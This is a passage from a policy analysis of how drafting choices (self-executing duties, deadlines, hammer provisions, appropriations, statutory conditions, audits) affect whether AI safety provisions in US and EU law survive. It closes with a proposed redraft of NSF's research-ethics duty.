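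Research on repeal gives more weight to organised supporters. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) describes how a law creates groups with a stake in keeping it, which makes the law harder to repeal. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, which presents a formal model, also uses the power of interest groups to explain whether presidents' unilateral actions last.

Safety duties are at a disadvantage because the people they protect often don't know they benefit. Social Security recipients know what they would lose if Congress cut the program. But if a law requires companies to test hiring software for bias, the companies know what the tests cost, while an applicant who gets a fair decision will probably never know that a test helped. Chip companies likewise had good reason to defend their subsidies but little reason to defend the conditions attached to them.

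In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied laws with a similar problem. Kelman (2008), *How to sustain reforms*, describes Patashnik's six case studies as reforms for the general public that lacked powerful interest groups behind them. Patashnik argues that such reforms last when they break up the old arrangement of interests and change the politics around them. In one of his cases, airline deregulation, the US government stopped setting fares and routes. Airlines then rebuilt their businesses around competition, and many would have lost from a return to the old system.

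None of the AI provisions has clearly changed its industry in this way. The EU's duties on general-purpose models may come closest, because the largest developers have organised their compliance work around the Code of Practice. Legislators did not change the main duties in the 2026 amendment, but the Commission hadn't asked to weaken them, so the companies' compliance work may have had no effect on that outcome.

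A constituency can also exist inside government. NSF's research-security office supported the agency's security rules, while the ethics duty had no comparable backing.

### Agreement with the government's aims

This explanation fits more of the cases in the table than the other three explanations do. The Trump administration kept or extended work on foreign influence, China and cyberattacks, and dropped or weakened provisions on discrimination and workforce benefits. The EU postponed its high-risk rules while its leaders were looking for ways to reduce burdens on business. Colorado's governor had doubts about the law from the day he signed it.

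The administration's view of a subject may also become more important at NSF. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, reports that NSF's draft grant rules would let the agency terminate an award because of "changes in priorities". If NSF adopts the rules, that view could determine whether even ethics research it has already funded continues.

There are exceptions in both directions. Intel's statutory worker commitments stayed in the contract, although officials had little wish to keep them. President Trump wanted stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, yet officials missed his deadline for new rules. NSF missed its ethics deadline, although there is no sign that President Biden opposed the requirement.

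The explanation can also become circular. If a provision's survival is the only evidence that the government wanted it, agreement with the government's aims will appear to explain every case. Aims that officials stated beforehand are stronger evidence, but even these don't always predict the result. NIST's framework still has its old text more than a year after the White House asked for changes, perhaps only because revision is slow.

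### How long laws and programmes last

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic programmes that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik said they had found that a programme has a 4% to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. If the risk were constant, about 34% to 40% of programmes would end or change form within a decade.

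Every AI provision in the table is still within that period. The oldest, NIST's duty to write a risk framework, became law in January 2021. The comparison is loose, however, because Berry and his colleagues studied whole programmes rather than individual provisions. The chip subsidies could count as a surviving programme even though Intel no longer has to meet many of its original conditions.

Research on repeals also points to the first decade. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015), Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead used historical newspapers and reference works to list major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. They also classified every bill introduced over 60 years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that someone writing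 a new law can add benefits to win votes, while a repeal offers only a choice between the current law and the old one.

Repeal depended on party politics. It was more likely when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long absence. One party's control of both Congress and the presidency only weakly predicted repeal. Ragusa and Birkhead found little evidence that lawmakers repealed laws to fix genuine problems. That is a reason to be cautious about the stated motives for weakening a safety duty, although the missing EU standards were a real problem.

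After the 2024 election, Ragusa correctly predicted that Congress would struggle to repeal the chip subsidies, partly because companies such as Intel stood to lose billions. He also gave the Inflation Reduction Act's clean-energy tax credits a good chance of surviving, noting that 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders not to repeal them prematurely. But Congress ended or shortened many of those credits in July 2025, so support within the majority party isn't always enough to protect a provision. Ragusa's findings also cover only formal repeal. He acknowledges that Congress can withhold funding and a president can change how agencies carry out a law, which is closer to what happened to the American safety provisions.

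Amendment is a more common threat than repeal. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) compared how long significant US laws lasted before Congress amended them. It found that laws made by diverse coalitions, including those passed when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, were amended sooner than laws made by strong, unified ones. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected how soon laws were amended.

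This suggests that safety clauses in bundled laws are at risk, because supporters may agree on the package without agreeing on the clause. But the CHIPS and Science Act fits the research poorly. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency when it passed, which should have made it more stable, and Congress has not amended the text of the ethics duty. The losses occurred at NSF and in Intel's contract, which a study of amendments would not capture.

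Scheffler offers a closer parallel because he follows separate provisions inside one large law, the Affordable Care Act. The law has survived more than 2,000 legal challenges and over 70 repeal attempts in Congress. But Congress removed its penalty for going without health insurance, abolished a board meant to control spending, and repealed a tax on generous health plans before it took effect.

Scheffler attributes such losses partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a bill pass make the resulting law easier to undo. Bundling can involve the same tradeoff. A vague ethics duty is easier for a coalition to accept than a precise one, but it gives NSF more freedom to do nothing. The parallel is limited because the health law gave millions of people visible benefits, and most safety duties don't.

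### The selection problem

Lawmakers tend to write strong clauses when a policy has strong support. Congress gave the ban on chip expansion in China a ten-year term and a severe penalty, and both parties still favour the policy. The ban might have lasted with looser wording too. Comparing how long strong and weak clauses last would therefore overstate the effect of drafting, because some of the difference comes from political support.

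Comparing NSF's duties doesn't remove this problem, because the duties had different political backing. Intel's worker commitments are better evidence because they stayed in the contract after official support had weakened, but they are only one case.

Close referendums allow a cleaner comparison, because proposals that barely pass have almost the same support as those that barely fail. Among close referendums in US states since 1900, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in effect a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Enactment itself therefore seems to have a large effect on whether a policy is in place long afterward. The most likely reason is that people stop paying attention after the vote, so the existing policy stays in place.

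Fading attention may protect a safety duty that companies already follow, but it may equally protect an agency that never wrote the rules. Referendums usually cover one policy at a time, so they can't show how well a clause would last inside a bundle.

The choice of cases creates a further bias. Patashnik warns that people think government programmes are immortal because they look at survivors such as Social Security and forget those that disappeared. The AI cases may instead be biased toward failures, since many are well known because companies fought them or presidents revoked them, while a dull reporting rule that everyone obeys gets little coverage. Other provisions died in committee and left almost no record. The share of successes in the table therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often safety provisions survive.

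## Drafting choices that protect safety provisions

Drafters can't control who will govern when a bill's duties fall due, but they can make those duties depend less on later cooperation. Ten drafting devices do this. Each protects against only some kinds of loss, and each has a drawback.

### Duties that start on their own

A self-executing duty guards against agency inaction because it binds without an agency having to act. California's SB 53 and the Texas ban on intentional discrimination took effect this way in January 2026, while the parts of those laws that needed state money or appointments stalled. A fixed application date guards against delay because anyone who wants more time has to get the law amended.

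Neither device can stop a legislature from changing the law, as the EU and Colorado did. Fixed dates can also arrive before companies know how to comply.

Drafters can reduce that drawback by separating the duty to test from the detailed method. The statute could require a company to test a hiring tool for unequal results before selling it and to keep the records. A standards body could add the method later, and companies would still have to test if the standard were late.

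### What deadlines achieve

When a duty requires an agency's work, drafters usually order the agency to take a specific step by a specific date. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines make agencies act faster, but only modestly. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) puts the average gain at a few months and cites Gersen and O'Connell's finding that about 8% of agency rulemakings had a statutory deadline.

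Agencies working to a deadline were more likely to issue interim final rules, which can take effect before the public has commented. Gersen and O'Connell also point out that a deadline draws staff and money away from work without one and can lower the quality of the decision.

Agencies met only about half of their statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014 (Atherley 2015, *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*). They met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set, perhaps partly because those dates were more realistic, since a judge can hear from the agency about what is feasible before setting a deadline.

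A deadline doesn't protect a rule's content either. *The Lost World of Administrative Law* (Farber and O'Connell, 2014) describes food-safety rules that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed exactly a year late. White House reviewers had held the drafts for a year and released them only after removing some testing and monitoring requirements. The FDA missed other deadlines under the same law, and in April 2013 a judge ordered it to propose new deadlines that it would meet.

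Politics affects how well deadlines work. *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with deadlines from 1995 to 2012, argues that timing depends on whether a rule is politically feasible and whether the agency has the capacity to write it. MacDonald and McGrath found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and they expect deadlines to work better then. Congress set NSF's ethics deadline while one party controlled both, but the deadline fell 19 months after the House changed hands.

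### What a court can order

In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management protect possible wilderness areas from off-road vehicles. Congress had told the Bureau to manage the land so as not to impair its suitability for preservation. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the groups. Under the general law on suits against agencies, a judge can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, and Congress had left the Bureau to decide how to protect the land.

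If an agency misses a deadline for issuing a rule, a judge can order it to issue the rule promptly but cannot dictate the rule's content. The Court gave the example of a law that required the Federal Communications Commission to issue certain regulations within six months.

By this test, NSF's duty to revise its proposal instructions within 24 months looks enforceable, though NSF could satisfy a court with minimal instructions. NIST's duty to update its AI framework "periodically" is much weaker. The Congressional Research Service describes a case about a law under which agencies "shall continue to review" their procedures. The court held that they didn't have to complete any review. But courts aren't consistent. Another court ordered an agency to set new limits on lead dust, even though the law provided only that it "may" amend its limits from time to time, because Congress had clearly wanted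 to eliminate the hazard quickly.

Courts also disagree about what a judge must do when an agency misses a deadline. Federal appeals courts in the western states hold that the judge must order the agency to act. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., weighs several factors first, including the agency's other work. It refused to make the FDA speed up one company's drug application, although the FDA had repeatedly missed its 180-day deadline, because every other applicant would have moved back in the queue. Congress could settle the question for a particular duty by writing that a court "shall order" compliance with the deadline.

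A plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring the case. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the agency caused and a court could remedy. Congress can create a right to sue, but it can't waive the injury requirement. Atherley notes that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed deadline, and in practice it can't sue the agency.

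A duty to publish information may be easier to enforce than a duty to consider something. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over information they believed election law required a group to disclose. Later decisions have made such claims harder to bring, and a plaintiff may now have to show that the missing information caused further harm.

Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must decide the best reading of an unclear statute themselves, where they used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation. If NSF claimed that ethical considerations were "applicable" to almost no proposals, a court would not have to defer to it. The decision also makes it harder for agencies to read a vague safety power broadly, so drafters need to spell such powers out. Agencies still have the discretion that Congress clearly grants, as it did when it let NSF's director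 weigh ethics "as deemed necessary".

### A default for when the agency is late

Congress can write a rule, known as a hammer provision, that takes effect automatically if an agency misses its deadline. Under a 1984 law on hazardous waste, certain disposal methods would become illegal if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't regulate them in time, which gave the waste industry a reason to want the regulations finished. A 1990 law on food labels used a milder default, under which proposed rules would become final.

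The Congressional Research Service considers hammers fairly effective, and more effective than deadlines alone. It found no reported court decision in a suit to force an agency to act under a hammer, probably because the default makes such a suit unnecessary. But hammers can distort an agency's work. In one case study, the agency met its deadline but neglected other duties, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions.

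A harsh default may punish companies for the government's delay, while a mild one may suit the agency so well that it never writes a better rule. Without a default, the FRONTIER Act's duty to hire a licensed assessor might never begin. A moderate default would let developers satisfy the duty by hiring any independent assessor who meets criteria in the statute until licensed ones are available.

### Money in the same law

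Congress can appropriate money in the law that creates a programme, as it did for the chip subsidies, so that supporters don't have to win a new vote every year. But this raises the bill's visible cost, and Congress loses a yearly chance to check on the agency.

An appropriation doesn't guarantee that the agency will spend the money. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president can ask Congress to cancel funding and may withhold it for up to 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. If Congress doesn't agree, the agency must make the money available. In August 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days ended, a tactic known as a pocket rescission.

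Trump used the tactic again in September 2026, for $810 million in health, education and other funding, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) repeats the agency's view that a president may not withhold money until it expires.

It is unclear who can enforce that view. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reported that an appeals court had decided only GAO could sue under the Act. The court later revised its opinion, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion of the foreign aid. The Washington Times (2025) noted that this was not a final ruling.

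GAO still hasn't sued. Senator Susan Collins told reporters that its acting head was wary of suing without Congress's direct approval, according to a Politico article quoted in fedbudgetguy's *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*. States and other groups have brought their own cases, partly on other legal grounds, and one judge temporarily stopped $56 million for housing services from expiring. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) notes that courts often cannot review how the government applies appropriations law.

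NSF's research money has not been safe either. The agency withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Congress had also said that no NSF directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that all six of the older research directorates fell by more than that, with the social sciences losing 40%.

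Drafters have three partial remedies. One is to make the money available until the agency spends it, because a pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire, but the agency can still delay spending it. GAO's *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations* (2025) found that the Energy Department had unlawfully held up money for a programme created by the 2021 infrastructure law.

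Drafters can also reserve a share of an existing budget. Widder reports that 41% of the 2025 budget of NSF's technology directorate went to small businesses because a statute required it. A small share for ethics research would need no separate appropriation, but it would shrink along with the budget. Ethics researchers also have much less political influence than small businesses.

Congress can also fund an agency from outside the yearly budget, though it seldom gives up this much control over spending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Trump administration tried to stop that funding. More than 20 state attorneys general sued in December 2025 and won the following September (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). Two other judges had ruled similarly (Berry,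 *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026). Independent funding gave the Bureau's defenders a strong case, but they still needed nine months in court.

### Statutory conditions and linked provisions

Intel's amended award showed that officials can drop a condition in a contract more easily than one in a statute. Rowe (2026) explains in *Judge blocks OMB from retroactively cutting grants to states* that federal regulations also let an agency end a grant that no longer serves "agency priorities". Ending a grant also ends any safety work it was paying for.

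A statutory condition needs its terms defined in the statute. The Commerce Department avoided the clawback in Intel's case by redefining "completion", which would have been harder if Congress had tied the word to actual chip production. But a statutory definition is rigid, and Congress, which knows less than the department about each factory, may choose one that fits some projects badly.

Lawmakers can also delay one part of a bundle until another is carried out. For example, a law could bar an agency from opening a new grant competition until it had issued its ethics instructions. The Congressional Research Service mentions a law that withheld part of certain offices' budgets until their agency finished a rule. This gives people who want the money a reason to care whether the safety duty is met.

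The evidence for linking benefits to safety duties is mostly indirect. Trump could drop the conditions in Biden's data-centre order and still offer the federal land because no statute linked the two. The direction of the link also matters. California made CalCompute depend on an appropriation, which it still hasn't received. To protect a safety duty, drafters should make the benefit depend on the duty being met, never the reverse. Even then, an agency might issue a token rule to release the money, and researchers could lose grants because of a delay they didn't cause.

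### State floors, audits and outside enforcement

A federal floor limits the damage from a weak federal law or a slow agency, but the industry has little reason to accept one. A compromise would be to override each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. This would close the gap the FRONTIER Act could create and give companies that want a single national rule a reason to press the agency to finish its work.

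A federal floor is weaker if states need federal permission to exceed it. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards, but only with a waiver from EPA. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Gamesmanship' In Nixing EPA Waiver Moves* reports that a federal judge blocked EPA's attempt to let Congress cancel those waivers under a fast-track procedure meant for agency rules.

Mandatory audits and public reports expose neglect that outsiders would otherwise miss. Much of what the public knows about the amended awards comes from GAO's reviews of the chip programme, which Congress required. NIST's AI testing center could stop publishing its reports because no law required them. But reporting alone can't make an agency fix a problem, and agencies spend staff time on many reports that few people read. A reporting requirement works better if the law sets the report's due date and contents, requires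 publication, and has someone outside the agency check the figures.

Outside enforcement helps when a regulator loses interest. Under the Endangered Species Act, anyone can petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species, and the Service must respond by a deadline. Atherley describes how the group WildEarth Guardians sued so often that the Service negotiated a plan for working through its backlog. The lawsuits made the deadlines effective but also gave one group a large influence over the agency's priorities.

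Congress could let state attorneys general, as well as the federal regulator, sue companies that violate their safety duties. State attorneys general have investigators and lawyers, and a new president can't order them to stop. Companies would probably resist this strongly because they would face more lawsuits and possibly conflicting interpretations of the law.

### European equivalents

Most of these devices exist in EU law in some form.

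| Device | EU equivalent | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-executing duties and fixed dates | EU regulations apply directly from the dates in their text | Late standards create pressure to move the dates |
| Court order against a late agency | Action for failure to act, in the EU Court of Justice | Individuals can rarely bring one |
| Default rule | Commission can write common specifications if AI standards are late | It doesn't have to |
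| Money in the same law | Funding programmes with multi-year budgets | The EU still approves spending each year |
| Conditions in statute | Conditions in the regulation that creates a fund | Officials settle many details in grant agreements |
| Linked provisions | Countries must meet certain conditions before the EU reimburses some regional spending | The Commission judges whether they have |
| State-law floor | AI Act lets countries protect workers more strictly | Countries have much less freedom elsewhere |
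| Audits and reports | European Court of Auditors; required Commission reviews | Neither can force a change |
| Outside enforcement | Complaints to national authorities; collective actions by consumer groups | Authorities have discretion, and national procedures differ |

An action for failure to act has succeeded against the Commission at least once over a safety rule. The Commission missed a December 2013 deadline for criteria to identify hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides, arguing that it needed an impact assessment first. Sweden sued with the support of Parliament and the Council, and won in 2015. The Commission still didn't adopt the criteria until 2017.

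### Redrafting NSF's ethics duty

Congress may soon have a chance to rewrite section 10343. According to Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), NSF needs a new authorising law before its authorities under the CHIPS and Science Act lapse.

NSF has responded to firmer wording before. Under the America COMPETES Act of 2007, another competitiveness law, NSF's director "shall require" institutions to describe a plan for training researchers in ethical conduct. The duty is now in the U.S. Code's *Responsible conduct of research* (2022). In 2009, NSF published the notice that put it into effect, which is listed in Thompson Grants' *Responsible Conduct of Research*. But NSF only required institutions to certify that they had a plan, not to include it in each proposal.

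Section 10343 is much looser, as is a neighbouring provision in the U.S. Code, *Ethical, legal, and societal considerations*, which requires the director to engage experts and seek public input, both "as appropriate". A stronger version of section 10343's duty on proposals could read as follows.

1. Within 12 months of enactment, the Director shall put into effect instructions requiring every research proposal to include a risk statement of no more than one page. The Director shall allow no more than 60 days for public comment.
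2. The statement shall describe any serious harm that the research, or a technology it makes possible, could foreseeably cause, and what the applicant will do to reduce the risk. An applicant who foresees no such harm shall explain which risks they considered.
3. If the Director misses the deadline in paragraph 1, every research proposal submitted more than 60 days later shall include the statement described in paragraph 2 until the instructions take effect. The Paperwork Reduction Act does not apply to this requirement.
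4. The Director shall make no research award until a person with relevant expertise has assessed the statement and recorded whether the award needs safeguards.
5. The Director may exempt a category of proposals only by publishing the reasons.
6. By 31 March each year, the Director shall publish the number of statements that identified a risk and the number of awards that NSF changed or refused as a result. The Inspector General shall check a sample every two years.
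7. Every three years, the Director shall complete and publish a review of the instructions. Existing instructions stay in force until new ones replace them.

The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires the White House budget office to approve new federal forms. Without the exemption, the office could delay the default.

The table compares the new wording with the current text in the U.S. Code.

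| Current wording | Proposed change | Failure it would prevent | Failure it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "where such considerations are applicable" | All research proposals, with published exemptions | NSF or applicants quietly deciding that the duty rarely applies | Broad exemptions that NSF openly defends |
| 24 months, with no default | 12 months, then an automatic requirement | NSF never writing the instructions | Congress postponing or repealing the duty |
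| "may include, as appropriate" | "shall describe" | Proposals that say nothing about risk | Standard text copied from one proposal to the next |
| "an assertion that no readily foreseeable" implications are apparent | Applicants explain which risks they considered | Denials with no explanation | Dishonest or careless answers |
| "as deemed necessary by the Director" | No award without an expert assessment | Statements that nobody reads | A hurried assessment, or an award despite a serious risk |
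| "shall encourage" updates in grant holders' annual reports | Yearly public figures from NSF, checked by the Inspector General | Neglect that outsiders can't detect | A weak Inspector General, or readers who don't care |

If this wording had been in the 2022 Act, applicants would have had to submit a risk statement by late 2023 even if NSF had done nothing. NSF would have had a reason to issue its own instructions, because otherwise applicants would choose their own formats. A court could not write the instructions for NSF, but the statute would already contain their main content.

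If NSF funded a quarter of its roughly 43,000 yearly proposals and each assessment took half an hour, the new duty would take about 5,400 hours of staff time a year, or three full-time employees. Training and difficult cases would add to this. The redraft doesn't solve the standing problem, because few people could show that a missing risk statement had injured them. Someone who wanted the yearly figures might have a better claim.

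### The case against strong drafting

Strong clauses can lose a bill the votes it needs. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Connecticut's SB 2 failed under threat of a veto even after the Senate had scaled it back. Drafters can sometimes avoid this by requiring less while making the duty more certain to take effect. For instance, the redraft requires only one page but gives NSF no way to postpone it. This won't satisfy opponents who were counting on the duty never taking effect.

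If only a vague clause can pass, supporters have to decide whether it is better than nothing. The clause gives them a text to strengthen later, but it also lets legislators say they have dealt with the problem. It seems worth accepting if supporters concede little in return, but not if they have to let the bill override state laws that already work.

If a court strikes down a subsidy, or Congress repeals it, a safety duty tied to that subsidy may end with it. Congress can include a severability clause instructing courts to keep the rest of a law when they strike down one part, though courts usually try to do so even without one. Drafters can also make the subsidy conditional on the duty while keeping the duty in force if the subsidy ends, but industry has less reason to accept that arrangement.

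No statute can bind a later legislature. Congress can repeal a duty, or suspend it through a yearly budget law that bars the agency from spending money on it. Drafting can only keep the duty from lapsing through neglect, so that opponents have to win a vote to stop it. That is a real advantage, since research on referendums suggests that policies tend to stay in force once attention fades.

The strongest objection in AI is that rigid rules quickly become outdated. A computing threshold that covers the most dangerous models today may miss them in two years. To avoid this, lawmakers can write the duty into statute and let an agency adjust the threshold. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission adjust its threshold. California's SB 53 takes a more cautious approach, in which a state department recommends new definitions each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

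Adjustable thresholds restore some of the discretion that the other drafting choices remove. An administration that disliked a duty could raise the threshold until the duty applied to nobody, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases. A safer clause would allow both increases and decreases, require a published finding that any newly exempt models don't pose the danger the law addresses, and keep the old threshold in force until the new one takes effect.

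Review clauses are another way to keep a law current, and they leave its duties in force. Under a sunset clause, the law expires unless the legislature renews it, so supporters must win a second vote, possibly after their coalition has broken up. A review clause should require the agency to complete and publish the review by a set date, since a duty merely to keep reviewing may be impossible to enforce. Reviews also give opponents a regular occasion to ask for weaker rules, so a yearly review may be too frequent for a duty that takes companies two years to implement.
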